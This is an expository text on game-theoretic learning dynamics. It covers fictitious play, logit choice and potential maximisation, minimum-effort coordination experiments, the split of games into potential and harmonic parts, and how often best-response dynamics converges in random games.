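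Even the frequencies need not settle at one point. Suppose Ana shows heads or tails, and Ben either guesses, paying her 1 if he is right and 0 if he is wrong, or pays her a flat fee of 1/4. In equilibrium Ben pays the fee and Ana shows heads with any probability between 1/4 and 3/4. Under fictitious play, Ana picks the side that would have earned more in total against Ben's past play. While Ben pays the fee, both sides earn the same, so she keeps showing whichever is ahead. Once she has shown heads more than 3/4 of the time, Ben does better to guess tails. This raises the total for tails until she switches, and then the same happens with the sides reversed. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, proved that Ana's frequencies do not converge in games like this, however ties are broken, if she starts with no prior record.

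Fictitious play can fail to converge when a network's edges have weighted potentials with incompatible weights. In one of Ewerhart and Valkanova's examples, three players in a triangle each care more about one neighbour than the other. Two of the pairs want to match and the third wants to differ. In the only equilibrium, all three players choose each strategy with probability 1/2, but the frequencies with which they choose the first strategy can move forever around six points, from (4/9, 8/9, 7/9) to (2/9, 4/9, 8/9) and so on. Moving from one point to the next takes as long as all the play before it. On a network without cycles, the weights are always compatible and fictitious play converges.

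### Slow fictitious play in a potential game

Panageas, Patris and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games*, constructed two-player games in which both players always get the same payoff but fictitious play takes extremely long. This is their game with six strategies each:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
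| **2** | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 0 | 10 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| **5** | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **6** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Play starts in the bottom left corner, where both players get 1. The payoffs from 1 to 11 form a spiral, and each step along it changes only one player's strategy. Best-response dynamics follows the spiral in ten moves to the only pure equilibrium, where the payoff is 11.

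Fictitious play follows the same spiral, but at each step the next strategy must first overtake the current one's past total. Let $t_k$ be the number of rounds spent at the cell that pays $k$. The mover's current strategy has earned $k-1$ in each of the $t_{k-2} + t_{k-1}$ rounds that the opponent spent on their previous strategy, while the next strategy would have earned nothing. In each round at the current cell, the next strategy gains only 1 on it. Hence

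$$t_k \ge (k-1)(t_{k-2} + t_{k-1}).$$

Even if every tie favours the next strategy, the numbers of rounds are 1, 1, 4, 15, 76, 455 and so on, and the players need 2,552,448 rounds before they first receive a payoff of 11. When each player has $n$ strategies, Panageas and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of rounds that grows like $4^n((n/2-2)!)^4$ under any tie-breaking rule.

Swenson and Kar, in *On the Exponential Rate of Convergence of Fictitious Play in Potential Games* (2017), reach a more favourable result for continuous time. In almost every potential game, and from almost every starting point, the distance to equilibrium eventually shrinks exponentially. We can infer little from this rate about how long play takes to get near an equilibrium, and the spiral delays play during that earlier phase.

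### Climbing and circling

Players can also adjust their probabilities gradually, raising the probability of whichever action currently earns more. Suppose each player continuously changes their probability at a rate equal to the slope of their expected payoff. In an exact potential game, this slope is also the slope of the expected potential, so the expected potential rises until every player stops adjusting.

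In the messaging game, let Ana choose app A with probability $p$ and Ben with probability $q$. Then $p$ changes at the rate $3q - 1$ and $q$ at the rate $3p - 1$. If $p + q$ starts above 2/3, both probabilities end up at 1, and if it starts below 2/3, both end up at 0. Play reaches the mixed equilibrium only if $p + q$ starts at exactly 2/3, and even a tiny change in that sum moves play away from it.

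In matching pennies, let $u$ and $v$ be the amounts by which Ana's and Ben's probabilities of heads exceed 1/2. The same rule gives

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 4v, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = -4u,$$

so $u^2 + v^2$ never changes and the players go round the equilibrium in a circle. Their average probabilities over time approach 1/2, but the probabilities themselves do not. Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System*, point out that a weight on a spring obeys the same equations, with Ana's probability as its position and Ben's as its velocity.

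They prove the same for zero-sum polymatrix games of any size and for a family of learning rules that includes multiplicative weights. If an equilibrium gives every strategy a positive probability and play does not start there, play stays at least some fixed distance away from it. How distance is measured depends on the learning rule. For coordination edges, the quantity that corresponds to energy is always zero, so its conservation does not constrain where play goes.

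In matching pennies, play moves away from the equilibrium when players update in discrete steps. If each player changes their probability by 0.05 times the slope of their expected payoff in each round, the distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1.04}$ per round. A distance of 0.05 grows to about 0.36 after 100 rounds.

Small changes to the rule make play itself converge. An optimistic player assumes the slope will change next round by as much as it just did, and so uses twice the latest slope minus the previous one. In matching pennies with the same step size, this shrinks the distance from equilibrium by about 2% per round in the long run, and the distance falls from 0.05 to about 0.006 after 100 rounds. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues proved in 2022 that optimistic rules of this kind bring play to approximate equilibria in all zero-sum polymatrix games if the step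 size is small enough.

Another change is to give players a small reward for randomising, as Ma's method for Markov games does. The reward pulls each player towards equal probabilities, so play spirals inward instead of circling. The spiral generally ends slightly away from the equilibrium, so the reward must shrink over time for play to get arbitrarily close. Hu, Soh and Piliouras study fictitious play with noisy responses, which works in a similar way, in networks where each node is a whole population of learners. They show that it can bring the members of each population to the same beliefs and the populations to an equilibrium.

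### Noisy choice and the potential

In logit choice, players usually make the better choice but sometimes err, and costly errors are rarer than cheap ones. At each step, chance picks one player, each with equal probability. That player then chooses strategy $a$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{u_i(a,\,s_{-i})/\eta}}{\sum_b e^{u_i(b,\,s_{-i})/\eta}},$$

where $\eta > 0$ measures the noise. As $\eta$ approaches zero, this becomes a best response. As it grows, the choice approaches a uniform random one.

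Play never stops under this rule, but the share of time it spends at each profile settles down. In an exact potential game, Lawrence Blume showed in 1993, in a study of players on a lattice, that the share is proportional to $e^{P(s)/\eta}$. To check this, take two profiles $s$ and $s'$ that differ only in player $i$'s strategy. The denominator above depends only on the others' strategies, so it is the same at both. Play goes from $s$ to $s'$ at a rate proportional to

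$$e^{P(s)/\eta} \cdot e^{u_i(s')/\eta},$$

and back at a rate proportional to $e^{P(s')/\eta} \cdot e^{u_i(s)/\eta}$. By the definition of an exact potential, $P(s) + u_i(s') = P(s') + u_i(s)$, so the two flows are equal. This holds for every such pair, so the shares do not change. Since play can reach every profile from every other, no other set of shares is stable.

In the messaging game with $\eta = 1$, play is at (A, A), where the potential is highest, 61% of the time and at (B, B) 22% of the time. With $\eta = 0.25$, the shares are 98.1% and 1.8%. As the noise shrinks to zero, play is almost always at the profile with the highest potential, whatever the gap in potential between it and the other equilibria.

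This result requires an exact potential, not just an ordinal one, because the flows balance only if the potential changes by exactly the mover's gain. It also requires players to revise one at a time. If Ana and Ben both revise in every round, their current choices belong to the two separate runs described earlier and become independent. With $\eta = 0.25$, they are on different apps 3.6% of the time, compared with 0.07% when one revises at a time.

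The selected equilibrium need not be the one players prefer. Milchtaich gives two games with the same potential:

| First game | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | −1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

| Second game | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0 | 0, −3 |
| **Bottom** | −3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In both games, the potential is 3 at (Top, Left), 1 at (Bottom, Right) and 0 elsewhere, so logit choice with little noise selects (Top, Left). This is the better equilibrium for both players in the first game, but in the second both would be better off at (Bottom, Right).

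Selection can also take very long. With $\eta = 0.25$, Ana and Ben need about 110 revisions on average to get from (B, B) to (A, A). With $\eta = 0.1$, they need about 44,000. In larger groups, the time depends heavily on the network. Suppose ten players all start on B. If every pair plays the messaging game, the potential must fall by 18 before it can rise towards everyone using A. If the players sit in a ring and play only with their two neighbours, it must fall by only 2, because once two adjacent players use A, the app can spread without lowering the potential further. The prediction for the very long run is the same in both networks.

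### The minimum-effort experiments

John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil tested how people choose among many equilibria in experiments that they published in 1990. Each of 14 to 16 people chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. Each then received, in dollars,

$$0.60 + 0.20 \times (\text{lowest effort in the group}) - 0.10 \times (\text{own effort}).$$

After each of ten rounds, the experimenters announced the lowest effort. For each of the seven effort levels, everyone choosing that level is a pure equilibrium. If everyone chooses 7, each gets $1.30, and if everyone chooses 1, each gets $0.70. A person who chooses 7 when someone else chooses 1 gets $0.10.

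In the first round, 77 of the 107 participants chose 5 or more and only two chose 1. From the fourth round on, the lowest effort was 1 in all seven groups, and by the tenth round 72% of participants were choosing 1. The experimenters then removed the cost of effort in most groups, and within five rounds nearly everyone chose 7. When they restored the cost, effort collapsed again. Most participants who played in fixed pairs ended up choosing 7, but choices remained spread out when participants changed partners every round.

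Monderer and Shapley noted that this game has an exact potential. With a benefit of $\alpha$ per unit of the lowest effort, a cost of $\beta$ per unit of one's own effort and $n$ players, it is

$$P(x) = \alpha \min(x_1, \dots, x_n) - \beta \sum_i x_i.$$

If everyone chooses the same effort $x$, the potential is $(\alpha - n\beta)x$, which is highest at effort 7 if $\alpha > n\beta$ and at effort 1 if $\alpha < n\beta$. In the large groups, $\alpha$ was 0.20 and $n\beta$ was at least 1.40, so the maximum is at 1. Without a cost of effort, it is at 7. The maximum matches what the large groups did in both conditions. For pairs, $\alpha = n\beta$, so all seven equilibria have the same potential, which does not explain why most pairs reached 7. Monderer and Shapley did not explain the match and allowed that it might be a coincidence.

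Ten rounds are also far too few for the long-run argument to apply, and the first-round choices alone largely explain the collapse. If we draw people at random from a population that chooses as the participants did in the first round, the chance that everyone chooses 5 or more is 52% for a pair and below 1% for a group of 15. Most people in a large group therefore find that they have chosen far above the minimum, and lower their effort. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, likewise proposes that players adapted step by step because they were uncertain about what others would do.

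### Changing the cost, the group and the network

Varying the cost of effort is a cleaner test, because it can leave the set of equilibria unchanged. In experiments published in 2005, Goeree and Holt had randomly matched pairs choose efforts between 110 and 170. Each person received the lower of the two efforts minus $c$ times their own. For any $c$ between 0 and 1, best responses are the same and every common effort is an equilibrium. The potential, however, is highest at 170 if $c < 1/2$ and at 110 if $c > 1/2$. By the last rounds, average effort was around 160 with $c = 0.25$ and around 126 with $c = 0.75$. Both averages lie inside the range, as expected if people choose with some noise. Goeree and Holt used the noise they estimated from these games to predict behaviour in three-player games.

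In a 2001 study, Battalio, Larry Samuelson and Van Huyck had groups of eight play one of three two-strategy games. The games had the same best responses but different stakes, meaning how much a player lost by not choosing a best response. The higher the stakes, the more often groups ended up at the safe equilibrium, which has the highest potential. Logit choice predicts this effect. But some groups with low stakes settled on the riskier, higher-paying equilibrium.

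Other experiments contradict the potential's prediction more directly. With the 1990 payoffs, the potential is highest when everyone chooses the lowest effort, in every group of three or more. Dirk Engelmann and Hans-Theo Normann found high effort in groups of up to six in Copenhagen, and effort was higher in groups with more Danish participants. Roberto Weber (2006) started with pairs, who coordinate easily, and slowly added newcomers who had seen the earlier rounds. Some of these groups kept their effort above the minimum even with twelve members, while effort fell to the minimum in groups that started with twelve. The potential depends only on the game's payoffs, so its prediction is the same for two groups of twelve with different histories.

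Some of these failures might come from measuring payoffs wrongly. If people care about each other, the potential should include that. Yan Chen and Sherry Xin Chen (2011) gave participants a shared group identity before they played the two-player game with $c = 0.75$. In the treatment that made this identity strongest, pairs from the same group learned to choose high effort. Suppose each player puts weight $w$ on the other's payoff and $1 - w$ on their own. The potential then favours high effort when

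$$c < \frac{1}{2(1-w)},$$

which for $c = 0.75$ means a weight above 1/3. This repairs the prediction, though only by adding a quantity that the experimenter does not control directly.

Experiments on networks have given mixed results. In 1998, Claudia Keser, Karl-Martin Ehrhart and Siegfried Berninghaus compared closed groups of three with players arranged around a circle. Everyone had two neighbours and faced the same payoffs, but closed groups tended to reach the higher-paying equilibrium and circles the safer one. A potential summed over pairs of neighbours does not explain this difference, because its maximum would be at the same choice in both arrangements. In an experiment that Alessandra Cassar published in 2007, people reached the higher-paying equilibrium more often on networks with a few long-distance links than on purely local or random ones, but results also varied widely between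 groups on the same kind of network.

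## Splitting a general game into a potential part and a cyclic part

Logit choice favours the profile with the highest potential only if the potential is exact. An exact potential exists only if the payoffs satisfy certain equations precisely, and measured payoffs almost never do. We can count these equations, and then ask how much of the theory still holds for a game that nearly satisfies them.

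### Counting the equations

When $n$ players have two strategies each, the space of all games has dimension $n2^n$, and Sandholm's count shows that exact potential games form a subspace of dimension $2^n - 1 + n2^{n-1}$. Polymatrix games form a subspace of dimension $2n^2$. Requiring an exact potential lowers that dimension by one for each of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of players, because the two players in a pair must influence each other equally.

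| Players | All games | With an exact potential | Polymatrix games | With an exact potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| 3 | 24 | 19 | 18 | 15 |
| 10 | 10,240 | 6,143 | 200 | 155 |

The shares for ten players, 60% and 77.5%, are high partly because they include dimensions that an exact potential doesn't restrict. For each combination of the others' choices, a player's two payoffs can be written as an average and a gain from switching, and an exact potential restricts only the gain. If we count only gains, potential games fill 1,023 of 5,120 dimensions (about 20%) in general and 55 of 100 (55%) among polymatrix games.

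Exact potentials are fragile because the space of 2×2 exact potential games has one dimension fewer than the space of all 2×2 games. If Ana got 2.01 instead of 2 when she and Ben both choose app A, the gains around the four-step loop would add up to 0.01 or −0.01, depending on the direction, and the messaging game would have no exact potential. Adding random noise from a continuous distribution to every payoff also destroys the exact potential with probability 1, however small the noise.

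Weighted potentials survive small payoff changes somewhat better than exact potentials do. With two strategies per player, a small change cannot flip the sign of a nonzero influence, so a polymatrix game on a tree keeps its weighted potential if both influences on every edge are nonzero. Each independent cycle in the network adds an equation that the influences must satisfy. When ten players all influence each other, there are 45 equations, one per pair, but the nine ratios between the players' weights can be chosen to satisfy nine of them, which leaves 36.

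### What survives a small change

If no payoff changes by more than 0.1, no gain changes by more than 0.2. A strict equilibrium, in which every player would lose by switching alone, therefore survives if every such loss exceeds 0.2. If every gain and loss in the game exceeds 0.2, the arrows between profiles keep their directions, so a game without loops of improving moves still has none. In the messaging game the smallest gain or loss is 1, so we could change every payoff by any amount less than 0.5 without changing which moves are improvements.

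A change in payoffs, however small, can remove the equilibrium of some game, because a player's preference between two actions may depend on an even smaller difference in payoff. *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2011) gives a two-player game whose only equilibrium depends on one player preferring a tiny payoff $\theta$ to 0. Changing $\theta$ to $-\theta$ removes the equilibrium and creates a loop in which one move raises the moving player's payoff by 2.

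Ties are the extreme case because an arbitrarily small change in payoffs can break them. Suppose three players in a triangle each earn 1 for every neighbour they match. The number of matching pairs is an exact potential, and a player whose neighbours differ is indifferent. If each player instead earns 1.01 for matching the next player around the triangle, that player prefers to match the next one. Best responses can then follow the same loop of six profiles as in the triangle with payoffs of 2 and 1.

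### Incentives as flows

Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, treat the gains as a flow on the graph of profiles. Every move by a single player carries a number, the mover's gain, and the reverse move carries its negative. They proved that every finite game is the sum of three parts:

- In the potential part, the gains around every loop add up to zero.
- In the harmonic part, the gains from all the moves that leave a profile add up to zero, at every profile. Incentives flow in as fast as they flow out, so they only circulate.
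- The nonstrategic part consists of payoffs that depend only on what the other players do, so it affects no choice.

The potential part comes from the function $\phi$ on profiles whose changes best fit the players' gains from deviating, in the sense of least squares. The remainder is harmonic, meaning that the remaining gains from leaving any profile sum to zero. Since $\phi$ already gives the best fit, the sum cannot be positive at any profile, because lowering $\phi$ slightly there would improve the fit. It cannot be negative either, because raising $\phi$ slightly would improve the fit.

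On one edge of the triangle with payoffs of 2 and 1, the first player earns 2 for a match, the second earns 1, and both earn 0 for a mismatch. The four strategy profiles form a square, and we can go round it once.

| Move | Gain | Potential part | Harmonic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) → (0,1) | −1 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| (0,1) → (1,1) | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| (1,1) → (1,0) | −1 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| (1,0) → (0,0) | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
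| Total | 2 | 0 | 2 |

On a square, each profile has one arrow in and one out, so a harmonic flow must be the same on all four moves. The potential part adds up to zero around the square, so the harmonic part accounts for the whole total of 2, or 0.5 per move. Subtracting it leaves a coordination game in which a match is worth 1.5 to each player. The harmonic part is matching pennies, where the first player wins 0.5 from the second if they match. Added together, the two parts give the first player 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 for a match and the second 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.

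Here this split coincides with the split into a common-interest game and a zero-sum game, but in general the two differ. Serna's prisoner's dilemma had a zero-sum part with payoffs of 1.5 and −1.5, but its harmonic part is zero because the game has an exact potential. A zero-sum game can also have a potential part. In the version of matching pennies where Ana wins 3 if both show heads, the gains around the loop are 4, 2, 2 and 4. The harmonic part accounts for 3 of each gain, and the rest is a potential game in which Ana gains 1 by showing heads and Ben gains 1 by showing tails, whatever the other does.

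### Harmonic games

At a pure equilibrium of a harmonic game, no player's gain from switching strategies is positive. These gains add up to zero over all players and strategies, so each gain is zero and every player is indifferent between all their strategies. Candogan and colleagues conclude that almost no harmonic game has a pure equilibrium. Every harmonic game does have an equilibrium in which all players choose uniformly at random. When all players have the same number of strategies, removing the nonstrategic part of a harmonic game leaves a game whose payoffs add up to zero in every profile.

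The nonstrategic part doesn't affect which profiles are equilibria, but it determines how good they are. In Serna's prisoner's dilemma, suppose each suspect gets an extra 2 whenever the other informs. Informing still gives a suspect exactly 1 more than silence, so both inform, but now each gets 3, and no other profile gives either of them more. Candogan and colleagues proved that in any finite game with a pure equilibrium, changing the nonstrategic part can make the pure equilibria exactly the profiles from which nobody can gain without someone else losing.

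### The split on a network

We can split a polymatrix game by splitting the game on each edge and adding up the results. Adding games preserves the conditions that define potential and harmonic games, because both conditions require certain sums to be zero. The potential and harmonic parts of a polymatrix game are therefore polymatrix games on the same graph, except that one-way links become mutual, as Arditti, Como and Fagnani (2020) proved in *Graphical Games and Decomposition*.

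Suppose Ana earns 1 for matching Ben's action, and Ben is indifferent to whether they match. The potential part is a coordination game in which each player earns 0.5 for matching. The harmonic part is matching pennies, in which Ana gains 0.5 from matching and Ben loses 0.5. Ben's incentive to match in the first game cancels his equal incentive to differ in the second.

When all players have the same number of strategies, this split again expresses the game as the sum of a coordination network and a zero-sum network, plus terms that don't affect any player's choices. The guarantees for each type of network do not carry over to the sum.

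*Separable Games* gives an example in which the potential and harmonic parts occupy different places in a network. Players stand in a line, choose 0 or 1, and get 1 if they agree with all their neighbours. A player in the middle gains 1 by joining two neighbours who agree and is indifferent if they differ, so matching each neighbour is effectively worth 0.5. For a player at the end, matching the only neighbour is worth 1. Each end link is therefore our worked edge with all payoffs halved. Arditti and colleagues find that the harmonic part consists of matching pennies on the two end links only. If we close the line into a ring, the harmonic part disappears.

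When payoffs are not pairwise, the split can create links between players who did not influence each other in the original game. For example, if players on a large ring each buy a tool or borrow a neighbour's, each player's payoffs in both parts depend on the choices of players two places away. These new influences cancel when we add the parts.

### Best responses near a potential game

*Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* defines the distance between two games as the largest difference between a player's gain from a move in one game and the gain from the same move in the other. We write $\delta$ for the distance from a given game to the closest exact potential game. For two players with two strategies each, $\delta$ is a quarter of the size of the total around the square, because spreading the correction evenly over the four moves minimises the largest change. Our worked edge has $\delta =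 0.5$, and ordinary matching pennies has $\delta = 2$. In larger games, finding the closest potential game is a convex optimisation problem whose size grows with the number of profiles.

If a game is at distance $\delta$ from a potential game, no player can gain more than $\delta$ by deviating alone from a pure profile that maximizes the potential of that nearby game. This bound is exact for matching pennies, which is at distance 2, because some player can gain 2 from every pure profile.

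Best-response dynamics need not stop there, but Candogan and colleagues proved that if the player who moves is chosen at random at each step, play eventually stays among approximate equilibria. At these profiles, no player can gain more than $h\delta$ by changing strategy alone, where $h$ is the number of profiles in the game.

1. Play eventually enters a set of profiles that it never leaves and in which it can return from any profile to any other. If the set has one member, that profile is a pure equilibrium.
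2. Otherwise, suppose some player could gain $a$ by moving from a profile in the set. Chance may pick that player, and play can then return to the profile by further improving moves. This makes a loop of at most $h$ moves with a total gain of at least $a$.
3. In the nearby potential game, the gains around the same loop add up to zero. Each differs from the actual gain by at most $\delta$, so $a \le h\delta$.

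The bound weakens quickly as games grow. With ten players and two strategies each, $h$ is 1,024, so a distance of 0.01 allows gains of up to 10.24, which may exceed the whole range of payoffs.

The random order also matters, because the result can fail when players move in a fixed order, although Candogan and colleagues say the assumption is not crucial. In the triangle with payoffs of 1.01 and 1, $\delta$ is 0.01 and $h$ is 8, so the bound is 0.08. If players move in the order 3, 1, 2 from the profile (1, 0, 0), they follow the loop forever, gaining 0.01 at each move. Yet at every profile on the loop, one player matches nobody and could gain 2.01 by switching. That player's turn always comes second, after another player has switched to match them and left them only 0.01 to gain. With a random order, the unmatched player eventually moves first, and play stops.

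Both difficulties disappear if players ignore gains of $\delta$ or less, as in the asymmetric networks described earlier. Play then stops in any order, at a profile where no player can gain more than $\delta$. In a polymatrix game with two strategies per player, we can also bound $\delta$ without looking at the profiles. The harmonic part of an edge changes each player's gain by $|g_{ij} - g_{ji}|/4$, so

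$$\delta \le \max_i \ \frac{1}{4} \sum_{j \in N(i)} |g_{ij} - g_{ji}|.$$

If 1,000 players have four neighbours each and the two influences on every edge differ by 0.04, then $\delta$ is at most 0.04, even though the game has $2^{1000}$ profiles.

Similar results hold for other rules. Under logit choice, the share of time spent at each profile stays close to the share the nearby potential predicts. When Ana's payoff is 2.01 in the messaging game, $\delta$ is 0.0025, and with noise of 0.25 the shares differ by at most 3 percentage points. This bound, too, becomes useless when there are many profiles. In fictitious play, if the game has finitely many equilibria and is close enough to a potential game, the frequencies of play end up near an equilibrium, and the gap shrinks to zero as $\delta$ does.

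Changing the units of players' payoffs can reduce the distance to the closest potential game. Doubling the second player's payoffs on our worked edge gives an exact potential game and doesn't change any best response. Candogan and colleagues show that finding the best weights and the closest potential game together is still a convex problem. In the triangle with payoffs of 2 and 1, no weights bring the distance to zero.

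### Asymmetric networks

Rokade and colleagues apply the same idea to linear-quadratic network games, where players choose amounts. We saw that players who ignore gains of up to $\alpha + \varepsilon$ stop after finitely many moves, where $\alpha$ plays the role of $\delta$. If every amount lies between −1 and 1, their bound is

$$\alpha = \max_i \sum_j |g_{ij} - g_{ji}|,$$

which has the same form as the bound for two strategies. It depends only on the differences between influences and not on how strong they are. Suppose $N$ friends all influence each other with strengths within $1/N^2$ of 1. Then $\alpha$ is at most $2/N$, which shrinks as the group grows. The total influence on each friend grows with the group, so the guarantee for players whose influences add up to less than 1 does not apply. One member could have ten times as much influence on everyone else, and be influenced ten times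 as strongly in return, without changing the bound.

A version of the result also holds for simultaneous play. All players adjust their amounts at once, each taking small steps in the direction that raises their own payoff and staying put while the slope of that payoff is small. If each player's payoff is concave in their own amount, play reaches profiles from which nobody can gain more than $2\alpha$ and remains among them.

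The results for random networks are limited. When each possible link exists with probability $p$, for example, they require $p$ to be within $1/N^r$ of 0 or 1, for some $r > 2$. There are fewer than $N^2$ possible links, so a large network almost certainly has either no links or all of them, and is symmetric in both cases. The small-world and star networks in the paper have the same limitation. One-way links weaken the bound. If 1,000 people follow someone who follows none of them back, and each link has strength 1, $\alpha$ is at least 1,000.

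In simulations with 100 players and 100 random networks, play always settled when players ignored small gains, after 851 moves on average. Ordinary best-response play settled within 10,000 moves in 89 of the networks. The average $\alpha$ was only 0.000078, so the experiment is a weak test of how asymmetry affects play. It mainly shows that play takes longer to settle when players pursue negligible gains.

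### The harmonic part as a predictor

The relative size of the two parts might predict whether learning converges, even in games far from any potential game. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) defines a score that rises with the share of the potential part. In the paper's experiments, no-regret learning rarely converged in games with scores below 0.4 and mostly converged in games with scores above 0.6. Games with higher scores were also more likely to have a pure equilibrium.

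Among economic games, the score was very low for all-pay auctions, where losing bidders also pay their bids, and learning did not converge in these auctions when bidders knew each other's valuations. The score was much higher for first-price and second-price auctions and for contests in which spending more raises the chance of winning, and learning converged in these games.

However, the size of the harmonic part can be a misleading guide to whether best-response dynamics converge. If a match is worth 1 to Ana and 100 to Ben, the potential part is a coordination game worth 50.5 to each, and the harmonic part is matching pennies with a stake of 49.5. The two parts are almost equal in size, but best responses still lead to a match after at most one move. In the triangle with payoffs of 1.01 and 1, the harmonic part has stakes of only 0.005 per edge, against 1.005 for the potential part, yet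 best responses can loop. The potential part has the same value at all six profiles on that loop, so the harmonic part alone determines each move.

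## How often best-response dynamics converges when payoffs are random

The guarantees so far depend on structure in the payoffs. To study games without such structure, theorists draw every payoff independently from one continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and the choice of distribution doesn't affect best-response dynamics. Against each combination of the others' choices, each of a player's $m$ strategies is equally likely to be the best response, independently across players and combinations.

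### Why about 63% have a pure equilibrium

With $n$ players and $m$ actions each, there are $m^n$ profiles. Each is a pure equilibrium with probability $1/m^n$, because each player's action is a best response with probability $1/m$, independently of the others. The expected number of pure equilibria is therefore exactly 1 for every $n$ and $m$. The probability that at least one exists is harder to compute.

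Take two players. Two equilibria cannot share a row or a column, so there are $[m(m-1)\cdots(m-k+1)]^2$ ordered lists of $k$ cells that could all be equilibria. Each list consists entirely of equilibria with probability $1/m^{2k}$, so the expected number of such lists is

$$E_k = \prod_{i=0}^{k-1}\left(1-\frac{i}{m}\right)^2,$$

which tends to 1 as $m$ grows. By inclusion and exclusion, the probability of no equilibrium is

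$$\sum_{k \ge 0} \frac{(-1)^k E_k}{k!} \;\to\; \sum_{k \ge 0} \frac{(-1)^k}{k!} = \frac{1}{e}.$$

The chance of at least one pure equilibrium therefore tends to $1 - 1/e$, about 63.2%. Heinrich and colleagues cite a 2000 theorem by Yosef Rinott and Marco Scarsini that gives the same limit if the number of players grows, or if at least two players' numbers of strategies grow. The limit is different if only one player's number of strategies grows. For example, in a two-player game where one player has two strategies and the other's number grows, the chance tends to 75%.

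### Two players

Many games with a pure equilibrium also have best-response cycles, and play may enter a cycle before it reaches an equilibrium. When a player faces an opposing strategy for the first time, their best response is a fresh random draw. Once a player's best response is a strategy they have used before, the opponent's reply is already fixed and play repeats itself. Play stops only if that strategy is the one the player is already using, in which case it has reached a pure equilibrium.

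As in the birthday problem, where a surprisingly small group is likely to include a shared birthday, the first return typically comes after a number of moves proportional to $\sqrt{m}$. By then the player has used a number of strategies also proportional to $\sqrt{m}$, and each is equally likely to be the one that recurs. Heinrich and colleagues give an exact formula for the probability that play stops and show that it approaches $\sqrt{\pi/m}$.

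Wiese and Heinrich (2020), in *The Frequency of Convergent Games under Best-Response Dynamics*, ask for more, namely that play stops from every starting profile. The two formulas give these figures:

| Strategies per player | Has a pure equilibrium | Play stops from a random start | Play stops from every start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 10 | 67.2% | 48.2% | 38.7% |
| 100 | 63.6% | 16.9% | 5.2% |

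With two strategies, the columns agree because the matching pennies pattern is the only one without an equilibrium and the only one with a loop.

With two players, choosing the next mover at random does not make best-response dynamics converge more often. A player who moves twice in a row changes nothing the second time, so play visits the same profiles as when the players alternate, but takes twice as long on average.

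Play converges more often if players make any improving change instead of always choosing their best response. Ben Amiet, Andrea Collevecchio and Kais Hamza proved in 2021 that, in large two-player games, such play almost always reaches a pure equilibrium when there is one. Under best-response dynamics, only one player can gain after the first best response, and that player has a single best response, so play that enters a loop can't leave it. There are usually many improving changes, and some of them lead out of the loop.

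### When the two players' payoffs are related

Karelas and colleagues compare independent payoffs with games where one player's table determines the other's.

| Relation between the payoffs | Expected number of pure equilibria | Chance of at least one, as $m$ grows |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 63% |
| Symmetric game | $2 - 1/m$ | 78% |
| Common-interest | $m^2/(2m-1)$ | 100% |
| Zero-sum | $(m!)^2/(2m-1)!$ | 0% |

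In a common-interest game, a cell is an equilibrium if its payoff is the largest of the $2m-1$ payoffs in its row and column. With ten strategies per player, there are 5.3 such cells on average. In a zero-sum game, the row player's payoff must be the largest in its column and the smallest in its row, and with ten strategies per player only about one game in 9,200 has such a cell.

Common-interest games have no loops. In zero-sum games and in games with independent payoffs, the number of loops in which each player uses $\ell$ strategies is approximately Poisson with mean $1/\ell$, for any fixed $\ell \ge 2$ and large $m$.

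Hlafo Mimun, Matteo Quattropani and Marco Scarsini studied two-player games where each cell of the payoff matrix gives both players the same payoff with probability $p$ and independent payoffs otherwise. For any fixed $p$ above zero, however small, best-response dynamics almost always reaches a pure equilibrium once there are enough strategies.

Marco Pangallo, Torsten Heinrich and Doyne Farmer (2019) simulated several learning rules, including fictitious play and reinforcement learning, in random two-player games ranging from zero-sum to common-interest. A game's best-response loops predicted whether the rules converged in it, even though players using these rules do not follow best-response dynamics.

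### Three or more players

With more than two players, the order of moves becomes decisive. Heinrich and colleagues prove that if players take turns in a fixed order, the chance of reaching a pure equilibrium is at most

$$\frac{6n\sqrt{\log q}}{\sqrt{q}},$$

where $q$ is the smallest number of combinations of the others' choices that any player faces. For 30 players with two strategies each, $q$ is $2^{29}$ and the chance is below 3.5%, although about 63% of these games have a pure equilibrium.

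When the next player to move is chosen at random, play almost always reaches an equilibrium if one exists. Amiet, Collevecchio, Scarsini and Ziwen Zhong proved this for games with two strategies per player as the number of players grows. In Heinrich and colleagues' simulations, it also held with more strategies, even in fairly small games. A random order lets play leave a loop if a second player could also gain by switching strategies at some profile on it, as in their three-player example.

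The order in which players move matters less in very small games. Three players with two strategies each have 4,096 possible patterns of best responses, of which 76.5% have a pure equilibrium. By Wiese and Heinrich's count, best-response dynamics under a fixed order converges from every start in 70.1% of the patterns.

Heinrich and colleagues also tried repeating a fixed sequence that includes some extra turns assigned at random. In three-player games, longer sequences led to an equilibrium more often, but the runs that reached one took longer.

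### When every profile leads to every equilibrium

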